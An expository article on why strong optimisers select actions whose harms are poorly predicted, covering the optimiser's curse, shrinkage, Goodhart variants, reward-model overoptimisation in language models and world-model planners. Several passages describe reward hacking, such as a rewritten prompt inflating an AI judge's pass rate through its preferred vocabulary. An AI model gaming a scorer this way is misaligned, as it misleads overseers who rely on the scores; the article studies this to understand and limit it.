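# Why optimisers favour actions whose harms are poorly predicted, and what limits this

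## How a search chooses actions by their predicted consequences

Many automated systems choose actions by search. A program generates many candidate actions, a learned model predicts the consequences of each, and the program carries out or recommends the one with the best prediction. Planners for self-driving cars work this way, as do programs that design drugs and some of the methods that make language models helpful. Engineers have checked the predictions against real outcomes for only some kinds of action. Some argue that a strong search tends to pick actions of the unchecked kinds, for which the model can predict no harm when the real harm would be serious. Parts of this problem are called reward hacking, model exploitation and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises it.

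### The parts

Every such system has a set of possible actions. An action may be a steering command, a paragraph of text, a molecule or a plan for a city's traffic.

The *consequence predictor* is a learned model that estimates what an action will lead to, or how good the result will be. One common type is the world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the change depends on an agent's actions. Given the present state and an action, it assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward. A program can chain these predictions to simulate a plan before anyone acts on it. Other predictors skip the intermediate steps and output a single number for the quality of the result. The *harm predictor* is the part of the consequence predictor that estimates an action's damage.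 It may be a separate model or one term in a larger model.

The *score* is the single number by which the search ranks actions. For an action *a* that affects many people, with a predicted benefit bᵢ and a predicted harm hᵢ for each person i, it is a sum over all of them:

score(a) = Σᵢ [ bᵢ(a) − hᵢ(a) ]

In practice, the sum is often cruder. *Learning to Move Cities* (Adepitan, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) trained a traffic controller on a weighted combination of total travel time, average delay, and penalties for overflowing queues and infeasible routes. The controller cut travel times by up to 51% on a small test network. A harm without its own term in the sum does not directly affect the score. This score has no term for crashes, so a routing change that caused more of them would worsen it only through the resulting delay, and only if the simulator modelled crashes.

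When predicted effects are added up over many people, separate errors about each person mostly cancel, but errors shared by everyone accumulate. Suppose a plan saves each of 400,000 commuters two minutes, for a total of 800,000 minutes. If the predictor overestimates the saving by one minute for everyone, perhaps because it misjudges a junction they all use, the total is wrong by 400,000 minutes. If it makes a separate one-minute error for each commuter, some too high and some too low, the total is typically off by about 630 minutes (the square root of 400,000).

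*Search* is any procedure that generates candidates and selects among them by score. It includes random sampling, gradient ascent (changing a candidate step by step in whatever direction raises its score) and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding high-scoring behaviour. *Search strength* is how hard the procedure pushes the score up. Researchers measure it by the number of candidates scored, the number of optimisation steps, or the distance from a *reference policy*, a known way of acting used as a baseline. An action's *optimism* is the amount by which its predicted value exceeds its true value.

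### Cars, chatbots and molecules

*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for simulated self-driving cars. Every tenth of a second, the planner generates 135 candidate sequences of acceleration and steering for the next 1.6 seconds, and a world model predicts what would follow from each. A candidate's score is the sum of the predicted rewards along the way and the predicted value of the situation at the end, minus 50 times the predicted collision probability averaged over the 1.6 seconds. Qu and colleagues chose the weight of 50 so that the penalty for a crash predicted with certainty from the first moment would roughly cancel a good candidate's total gains. The planner then shifts its sampling towards the 16 best candidates, repeats the round once, and executes the first action of a weighted average of the best. This average isn't necessarily the top-scoring candidate,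 although under some mathematical assumptions it converges on that candidate as the number of samples grows.

With a language model, the actions are responses. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which a language model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses, and a reward model turns a prompt and a response into a number that is higher for better responses. The simplest search is *best-of-N*, in which a program draws N responses from the reference policy (here, the unmodified language model), scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does the search during training, adjusting the language model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable.

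*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) puts both methods into one formal setup and adds a third, automatic prompt rewriting. In one production system, a rewritten prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the stated reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding actual defects did not change. The setup also links two measures of search strength: the number of candidates, N, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy. Under a bound that Wahi takes from earlier work, the divergence for best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand.

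In these systems, predicted harm is sometimes hard to separate from predicted benefit. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), developers generally train one reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness together, or combine two models by rule of thumb. Safe RLHF instead trains a reward model r on people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model c on their judgements of harmfulness. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, it then maximises the average of r − λ(c − d), where d is the average harm that the developers permit and λ is the weight on harm, which is adjusted during training. This is again predicted benefit minus weighted predicted harm, but because the limit applies to average harm, a system can meet it and still occasionally cause severe harm.

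In drug design, the harm predictor is often used to reject candidates instead of lowering their scores. *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*, from MIT News, describes a project that generated more than 36 million possible compounds. In one branch, two algorithms produced over 29 million molecules. The researchers screened these for predicted activity against the bacterium *S. aureus* and discarded any that were predicted to be toxic to human cells or that resembled existing antibiotics. About 90 remained. The team managed to make and test 22 of them, and six showed strong activity in the laboratory. The team had deliberately searched unfamiliar chemistry because bacteria already resist many known antibiotics.

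### Tested actions, and three conditions of a prediction

*Tested actions* are the kinds of action for which people have compared predictions with real outcomes and found the predictions accurate enough. Toxicologists have a close equivalent. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), guidance for regulators on models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure, calls for every model to have an "applicability domain", the region of structures and effects in which it predicts with a given reliability. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) counts a molecule as inside the domain if its similarity to the closest match in the training data exceeds a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold makes predictions more reliable but shrinks the region.

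An action is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the data on which engineers trained or tested the model. This overlaps with being untested, but a molecule can resemble the training data and still belong to a class on which nobody compared the predictions with outcomes. An action can also be well tested for its benefits but not for its harms. Yoshizawa and colleagues had to give each predicted property its own domain because each predictor had learned from different data. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), a study of computer-designed scents, found that 81.1% of the chemically reactive compounds lay inside the domain of the model that predicted smell, but being inside that domain gave no information about whether they were safe to inhale.

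A prediction can be in one of three conditions, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

A prediction may be *noisy*. Testers have compared predictions of this kind with outcomes and know the typical size of the errors, and the predictions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model this as the true goal plus random noise. They distinguish it from cases where selection pushes into a region in which the learned relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.

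A prediction may be *known to be wrong*. Some developers publish lists of chemical classes on which their model fails, and under the OECD framework, assessors should give such predictions no further consideration unless someone can justify an exception. These cases are fairly easy to handle, since a programmer can remove chemicals in those classes from the search.

In other cases, nobody has ever checked the prediction, and the number alone doesn't show whether it is excellent or worthless. The OECD framework points out that a model that works by recognising dangerous fragments of molecules will output "no effect" both for a harmless molecule and for a harmful one whose fragments were missing from its training data. This uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce, and not from chance in the outcome.

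Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, explain how never-checked regions arise in drug safety. Models learn from compounds that companies chose to make and test. Chemists dropped many others early, some of them over safety worries, and those left few or no records of what they would have done to a patient. Generative programs now propose similar compounds again. Dunn and Beltran split the gap between a model's error in its new use and its error on the recorded tests into three parts:

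error in use − error on record = (change of context) + (change of candidates) + (effect of who got tested)

The recorded tests measure prediction error only for the compounds that were tested. Statisticians can often correct for uneven testing by giving more weight to under-represented cases, but if a rule kept every compound of some kind from being tested, there are no cases to reweight. A published accuracy figure can therefore stay the same even when the tests provide no evidence about accuracy in a new use. Dunn and Beltran do not infer that the missing compounds were toxic, because chemists also abandoned compounds when synthesis failed or for commercial reasons, and some of the old safety rules may have been mistaken.

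### A city with 10,000 traffic plans

Suppose a city's computer must choose among 10,000 traffic plans. Of these, 9,900 are familiar plans that retime signals and reassign lanes on the existing roads, and engineers have compared many predictions for such plans with what happened. The other 100 are unusual plans that close bridges or reverse main roads. This division has some basis in practice. *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks* (2026) observes that researchers mostly test learned traffic models on a fixed road network while varying conditions such as demand, and pay less attention to networks whose structure changes.

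| | Familiar plans | Unusual plans |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 9,900 | 100 |
| True value: mean | 0 | −2 |
| True value: standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction error: standard deviation | 0.5 | 5 |

True value means the net benefit to all residents, on a scale where the average familiar plan is worth 0. Values and errors both follow normal distributions (bell curves). The errors average zero in each group and are independent of the true values and of one another, so the predictor has no built-in preference for unusual plans. Unusual plans are clearly worse on average than familiar ones, and a random draw would pick one 1% of the time. The tenfold gap in error is a generous assumption. In *BOOM*, a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) found that even the best model's average error was three times as high out of distribution as in distribution.

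The computer ranks all 10,000 plans by predicted value, without using the group labels or the error sizes, and returns the top one. Is that plan familiar or unusual, and what is its true value?

### The argument

The claim is that a strong search will tend to select an untested action whose score leaves out a serious harm. It rests on four premises.

1. The search takes the action with the top score. This is close to a definition, though real systems soften it, as the driving planner does by averaging over its best candidates.

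2. Prediction errors are larger on untested actions. The BOOM result supports this for molecules. Theorists sometimes assume an extreme version: *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) models a reward predictor whose errors arise only out of distribution. Wahi objects that a scorer can also be badly wrong about quite ordinary outputs.

3. A stronger search reaches more of the untested actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N in best-of-N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. Against this, as Wahi notes, a search may travel a long way from its starting point in directions where the scorer stays accurate.

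4. Harms are prominent among the errors there. *GEMS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing safer chemicals, describes computer predictions of toxicity as less mature than predictions of how strongly a drug binds to its target, and the missing records that Dunn and Beltran describe point the same way. If this premise fails, the other three still give reason to expect that the chosen actions will disappoint, but no particular reason to expect that they will hurt anyone.

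## Why the highest-scoring action is usually overrated

The first premise, that the search takes the action with the top score, is enough by itself to make the chosen action's score too high on average. This happens even if the predictor is unbiased, meaning that its errors for any given action average zero.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the highest-scoring option is usually overrated in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. The paper defines an option's true value as what the analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. A study with a limited budget, such as $50,000, gives only an estimate, which may be too high or too low. Overestimated options are more likely to rank highest and be recommended. Economists already knew of a similar effect in auctions, called the winner's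 curse. Thaler (1988) suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class, where the average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. Many recent papers use the name "winner's curse" for both effects.

Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's optimism (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as B's. B is the same option whatever the estimates turn out to be, so its optimism averages zero. A's optimism therefore averages at least zero. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out, this average is exactly zero only if B always has the highest estimate.

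### Growth with the number of options

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With two options the average disappointment is 0.56, and with ten it is 1.54.

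For a larger number of options, N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴. A better-known but less accurate approximation is √(2 ln N).

| Options (N) | Expected disappointment, in error standard deviations | √(2 ln N) |
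|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The crude rule always gives too high a figure, and the ratio between the two columns approaches 1 only slowly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn against using it for small numbers of options. For four options, it gives 1.67, when the correct figure is 1.03. The rule still shows the general pattern that considering more options increases the disappointment, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

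Every option in these examples has errors of the same size, so the optimiser's curse gives no reason to expect the search to pick an unusual action. That expectation depends on the second premise, that errors are larger for untested actions.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ more, because the best option then tends to score highest. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in the simulation made the published disappointments too small. In their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the expected disappointment rises from 0.22 to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one error standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two apart. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the old numbers without the correction.

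Shared errors also weaken this effect. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the decision maker will pick an overrated option. If the errors are always identical, the chance is 50% and the average disappointment is zero. In the city, a predictor that overrates every plan by the same amount gives no plan an advantage, but a misjudged junction matters if only some plans send traffic through it.

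### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with what people knew beforehand about options of that kind. Suppose that the true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This is the *prior*. Each estimate e is the true value v plus a normal error with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value v, given the estimate e, is proportional to

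exp[ −(v − m)² / 2τ² ] × exp[ −(e − v)² / 2σ² ]

This product is another normal curve, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives (v − m)/τ² = (e − v)/σ². Solving for v gives

expected true value = m + [ τ² / (τ² + σ²) ] × (e − m)

The fraction in brackets is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. If errors are small compared with the real differences between options, the fraction is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. If errors are much larger than those differences, the fraction is close to 0 and the best guess is close to the prior mean. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the prior mean *shrinkage*.

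For the 9,900 familiar traffic plans, the prior mean is 0 and the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. The predictions have a standard deviation of about 1.12, and the highest of 9,900 normal draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring familiar plan will have a predicted value of about 4.3. Its expected true value is 0.8 × 4.3, or about 3.4.

A prediction can be 0.9 too high without the choice being bad. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates prediction error from bad choice by comparing the forecast with the true value of the chosen option and with that of the best option. The first gap minus the second is the *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. On average, the forecast is 0.86 above the true value of the chosen familiar plan and 0.45 above that of the truly best one, which is worth about 3.85, so the regret is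 0.41.

Shrinkage can't recover that 0.41, because multiplying every prediction by 0.8 leaves the ranking unchanged. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate, and that the decisions themselves need not be bad. But the estimate matters when the city can also decline to act. If carrying out the plan costs the equivalent of 4 units, the city would go ahead based on the raw prediction of 4.3 but not the shrunken one of 3.4.

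The formula doesn't contain N, even though the curse grows with N, because a larger search finds higher predictions and the formula subtracts more from a higher prediction. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that leaving N out is correct, because a Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account and so should be the same whether somebody chose the option in advance or because it scored well (recounted in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, 2008). Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove that this also holds if analysts look only at results above some threshold, provided that each option's true value is a fresh draw from the prior. It fails if a company tests a single change many times and counts only the tests that the change passed.

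### How well the remedy works

Mudd and colleagues at Meta tried shrinkage on 167 of the company's online experiments, each of which Meta had repeated on new users. Shrinking every result towards the same mean cut the average error, measured against the repeats, by 12%. A variant that shrinks extreme results less cut it by 21%, because some of the large effects were real. In simulations where very large true effects were common enough, shrinking every result towards the same mean did worse than no correction. The variant barely changes the most extreme predictions, which helps only if they usually reflect real value and not large errors. This is a weakness when a search is strong and some predictions are unchecked.

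Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a separate check with 16 questions, the winning rewrites' measured advantage over the average rewrite was 5.0 points too high, and shrinkage brought it within 0.6 points of the true value. Yet also requiring the shrunken gain to be positive before accepting a rewrite did not produce better final instructions. They were on average 2.1 points worse than with the simple rule, although that difference could be chance.

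In both studies the researchers could calculate the size of the errors from the number of users or questions. No such calculation is available for untested actions. Suppose a plan has a predicted value of 4.3 and the prior is the one for familiar plans, but nobody knows the error size. If the error standard deviation is 0.5, the expected true value is 3.4. If it is 1, the expected value is 2.2, and if it is 2, the expected value is 0.9. Average accuracy on past cases doesn't establish which error size applies. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), on choosing among ways to reorganise a company, shows that the loss from choosing by estimated value is at most twice the largest valuation error, plus any value the search failed to find. A better search reduces only the second part, and average error on a validation set does not reveal the largest error among untried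 arrangements.

### Objections to the remedy

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) presented shrinkage to a wider audience as a fairly straightforward solution, but several commenters disagreed. One said it wasn't obvious which prior to use. Ben-Haim likewise asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

The usual reply is to estimate the prior from past cases, as Meta did. This is reasonable if the new option resembles the old ones, but that is in doubt for an untested action. Expressing ignorance through a very wide prior isn't safe either, because the less people know, the wider they make the prior and the less it corrects the estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that people's priors are generally wider than the true distribution, so some of the bias remains. If the city's engineers assumed a standard deviation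 of 10 for the true values, the 4.3 would shrink only to 4.29.

Another commenter objected that shrinkage just replaces one batch of estimates with another, and might hide old mistakes. Smith and Winkler have a good answer to the first part. If the prior and the error sizes are right, each shrunken estimate equals the average true value of options with that evidence, so choosing the highest brings no disappointment on average. If they are wrong, this guarantee fails and shrinkage might still hide old mistakes. But taking predictions at face value also requires an assumption, either that they contain no error or that the prior is infinitely wide. A rough guess at the error size will often be an improvement, though the Meta simulations show that a bad enough prior can make things worse.

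Correcting the scores by shrinkage can reorder the options when their errors differ in size. Critics also complain that the correction usually leaves the choice unchanged, which is true when all the errors are equally large.

One alternative that needs no prior is to choose with one set of estimates and forecast with a second, independent set. Hu and Tang did this for the language models by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions, which cut the typical error in the measured gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the second set must not share the errors of the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no policy has any real benefit, yet a model of the wrong form predicts a substantial gain for the policy it ranks highest. Splitting the data doesn't help, because models fitted to separate samples have the same error.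 A truly independent estimate for an untested action may require trying the action on a small scale.

Ben-Haim prefers to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option whose estimate could be most wrong without its value falling below that minimum. An option's margin for error is (estimate − minimum) / error scale. The method doesn't use probability distributions, but it still requires knowing how large the options' errors are relative to one another. If the error scales are all equal, the method again picks the option with the highest estimate.

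### Why a harm limit does not escape the effect

Instead of maximising, a developer might accept any action whose predicted harm is below some limit. The antibiotic project did something similar when it discarded molecules that its models predicted to be toxic. But *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) explains that estimates are systematically too favourable when people choose uncertain options because their estimates passed a threshold. Some actions will pass a harm limit only because the predictor underestimated their harm.

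If 1,000 actions each have a true harm one error standard deviation above the limit, all of them should fail. But if the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, about 159 will pass. A calculation by Hu and Tang for a similar case implies that the predicted harms of those 159 will be too low by 1.53 standard deviations on average, which puts the average prediction about half a standard deviation below the limit. This happens without any search for a maximum, and even when the errors have the same spread for every action.

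van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove a related result for experiments: among results that pass a significance test, the relative overstatement is worse when the experiment had less chance of detecting the effect. By the same reasoning, a harm limit is least reliable when the harm predictor is noisy.

One advantage of accepting every action that passes a limit, rather than taking the top score, is that the average error among accepted actions doesn't grow with the number of candidates, although the number of harmful actions accepted does. A stricter limit lets fewer harmful actions through, but those that pass have larger errors. If the true harm is two standard deviations above the limit, only about 23 in 1,000 pass, and their predicted harms are too low by 2.4 standard deviations on average.

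## Why a stronger search ends up on unusual actions

The optimiser's curse makes the winning action look better than it is, but it doesn't favour any kind of action when all errors are the same size. In the traffic example, the predictor makes larger errors on unusual plans than on familiar ones, and this changes which plan wins.

### The traffic plans, solved

The true values and errors are normal and independent, so the predictions in each group are normal too, and the variances add:

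familiar plans: mean 0, standard deviation √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1

unusual plans: mean −2, standard deviation √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1

Predictions for unusual plans are lower on average but vary much more. The table shows how many plans should score above various levels.

| Predicted value above | Familiar plans (of 9,900) | Unusual plans (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,950 | 35 |
| +2 | 364 | 22 |
| +4 | 2 | 12 |
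| +6 | almost none | 6 |

Familiar plans outnumber unusual ones at moderate scores. Hardly any familiar plans reach the highest scores, because a score of +6 is more than five standard deviations above the average for familiar plans.

The best familiar plan will score about +4.3. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unusual plan will score about −2 + 2.51 × 5.1 = +10.8. About 11% of unusual plans score above +4.3. The chance that none of the 100 does so is roughly 1 in 100,000, so the highest-scoring plan is almost certainly an unusual one.

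The shrinkage formula gives its expected true value. For unusual plans the prior mean is −2, and the fraction is 1/(1 + 5²) = 1/26:

expected true value = −2 + (10.8 + 2)/26 ≈ −1.5

The computer picks a plan with a predicted value of +10.8 and a true value of about −1.5 over a familiar plan with a true value of about 3.4.

A weaker search does better. Suppose the computer scores fewer plans, each with a 1% chance of being unusual. A sample of 100 contains one unusual plan on average. The best familiar plan in it scores about 2.8, and an unusual plan beats that 17% of the time. Since the sample may contain no unusual plan or several, the overall chance of an unusual winner is 16%. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives these results:

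| Plans scored | Chance that the winner is unusual | Winner's average predicted value | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 16% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 6.1 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10.8 | −1.5 |

The predicted value keeps rising down the table, while the true value rises and then falls. Someone who saw only the predictions would conclude that the largest search was best.

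If the engineers knew the error sizes, they could shrink each prediction by the right amount for its group. An unusual plan would then need a raw prediction of about +140 to match the best familiar one, and the computer would choose the familiar plan. But nobody knows the error size for untested plans.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, gives a smaller example. Five actions are each worth $10, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad actions about 90% of the time.

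### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant call the ordinary disappointment that comes from noise *regressional Goodhart*. They use *extremal Goodhart* for cases where selection moves into a region where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds.

They describe two ways this can happen. In *model insufficiency*, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that fits only the range they observed. For example, a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well and be badly wrong further along. In a *change of regime*, the relationship itself differs between regions. For example, wind gauges may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for, so the link between measured wind speed and damage changes above that speed.

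The distinction affects how hard the city should search. If the city had only familiar plans, the winner would be overrated, but a larger search would still find better plans, because each extra unit of predicted value would bring 0.8 units of true value on average. With extremal Goodhart, a larger search can make the result worse.

The traffic example has features of both. Its prediction errors average zero for familiar and unusual plans alike, as in the regressional case. But an extra unit of predicted value corresponds, on average, to 0.8 units of actual value among familiar plans and only 0.04 among unusual ones, so the relationship between predicted and actual value changes as the search moves from one group to the other. The problem would be even worse if the predictor systematically overrated unusual plans.

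### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. They then searched for responses that the proxies scored highly, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N with up to 60,000 candidates.

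The true reward first rose and then fell as the search got stronger. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the curves fit these formulas:

best-of-N: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly the gain disappears. For best-of-N, the curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of 60,000.

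"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" argues that ordinary noise can't explain why the true reward fell as optimisation against the proxy increased. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of the true reward, the expected true reward would always rise with the proxy's score. The paper therefore attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which responses move away from the proxy's training data. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately from other explanations. It also left out the mistakes that human judges make, because a model supplied the true reward.

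### How often the predictor is wildly wrong

The effect of a strong search also depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

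Suppose an action has a score of about 10, which is the sum of its true value and an error. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the error alone exceeds 10 is about 1 in 10²³. The chance that the true value and the error both exceed 5 is about 1 in 10¹³, ten billion times higher. An action with this score is therefore probably both overrated and very good.

Now suppose that the error follows a power law and exceeds any large number x with probability 1/x³. The error alone exceeds 10 once in 1,000 cases, while the chance that the true value and the error both exceed 5 is about 2 in a billion. Nearly every action with a score of 10 will therefore have an ordinary true value and an error near 10.

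Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They select all actions that score above a threshold and let the threshold rise without limit. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true values have no upper bound, the average true value of the selected actions also rises without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the true values, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to the average for all actions. "Catastrophic" in the title means that selection ends up achieving nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

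El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several intermediate cases. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, stricter selection first improves the goal and then returns it to its starting level. With exponential errors, the goal rises and then levels off. Even when the errors are heavy-tailed, the score remains an excellent guide if the true values have an even heavier tail, because most of the extreme scores then belong to extremely good actions.

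Most of these results assume that an action's error is independent of its true value. That assumption fails if unusual actions are both worse and harder to predict, as in the traffic example. The errors in that example are a mixture of two normal distributions and therefore light-tailed, so the winner's true value eventually starts to rise again as the search grows. But the city would have to score roughly 10²⁶ plans before that value got back to 0.

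Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which making a predictor more accurate makes the outcome worse. True values are normal with a variance of 1. If every error is normal with a variance of 4, raising the selection threshold keeps finding better actions. But if the predictor becomes perfect for actions with true values below −1 or above 1, the average true value of the selected actions falls to 0 as the threshold rises. This happens because only mediocre actions still have errors large enough to produce extreme scores.

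Dependence can do more damage than that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but very large errors are more common where the goal is worse. Strong selection then makes the goal infinitely bad. But Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that selection keeps improving the goal even when the goal and the error are correlated, provided the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error.

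Kwa and colleagues also used two open reward models to score random and machine-written text, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, although the researchers could not observe the errors directly. They think the fall found by Gao and colleagues comes from dependence, meaning that the responses whose proxy scores are most inflated are also bad ones. If so, developers can't rule out the problem by showing that a predictor's scores have light tails.

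### Plans that look better without being better

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of search in a planner for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot's world model predicts how a compressed description of the camera image will change during a sequence of actions. A plan's score is the predicted distance between where the robot ends up and its current subgoal, so lower is better. The standard planner starts with random action sequences and adjusts them for up to 90 gradient steps. The researchers did not retrain the world model.

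The robot was simulated, so they could save its exact physical state, carry out one plan, reset, and carry out another. This let them measure each plan's optimism, defined here as its true distance minus its predicted distance.

The first experiment tracked the search from 720 saved states. The true distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling throughout, and optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the real improvement came in the first 10 steps, and the remaining steps mainly lowered the predicted distance.

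In the second experiment, they compared three sources of plans at 300 saved states, with eight plans from each source:

- *Searched plans* were the winners of eight separate gradient searches, each with 100 starting points and up to 90 steps.
- *Recorded plans* were action sequences from the training data that began in similar states.
- *Proposed plans* came from a generator that had learned from the training data to suggest actions leading from a given state to a given goal.

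| | Searched | Recorded | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean optimism | 17.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and true distance | −0.03 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| How often the model picked the best of the eight (chance: 12.5%) | 12.0% | 27.0% | 22.0% |
| True distance of the plan it picked | 24.3 | 30.1 | 23.0 |

The same world model gave useful rankings of recorded and proposed plans but did no better than chance on searched ones. This may be partly because all eight searched plans had won a search, so their predicted distances were probably similar and even a good model would have trouble ranking them. That similarity can't explain the optimism, which was nine times as high for searched plans as for recorded ones.

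The bottom row is more favourable to search, because the searched plans took the robot closer to its subgoal than the recorded ones, which nobody had chosen for that subgoal. In this experiment, a strong search made the predictions unreliable, but the outcome was no worse than that of unplanned behaviour.

#### Comparing plans and improving them

Liu and colleagues explain why a model can be good at ranking plans and bad at guiding a search. If ε(a) is the optimism of plan a, then

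predicted distance = true distance − ε(a)

When a model ranks a fixed set of plans, only differences in error between the plans can change the ranking. The loss from picking the wrong plan can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the set.

Gradient search instead changes each plan in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance. That direction has two parts:

−∇(predicted distance) = −∇(true distance) + ∇ε(a)

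The slope that the search follows is the true slope plus the slope of the model's error. Following the first brings the robot closer to the goal, while following the second makes the model's prediction more optimistic. Even a small error can have a steep slope. For example, an error of 0.01 × sin(1000a) is never larger than 0.01, so it would hardly affect a comparison between plans whose scores differ by 1. But its slope can be as large as 10, which would outweigh a true slope of 1. Once a plan is near the best that the robot can do, the true slope is close to zero, so the error determines most of the search's direction.

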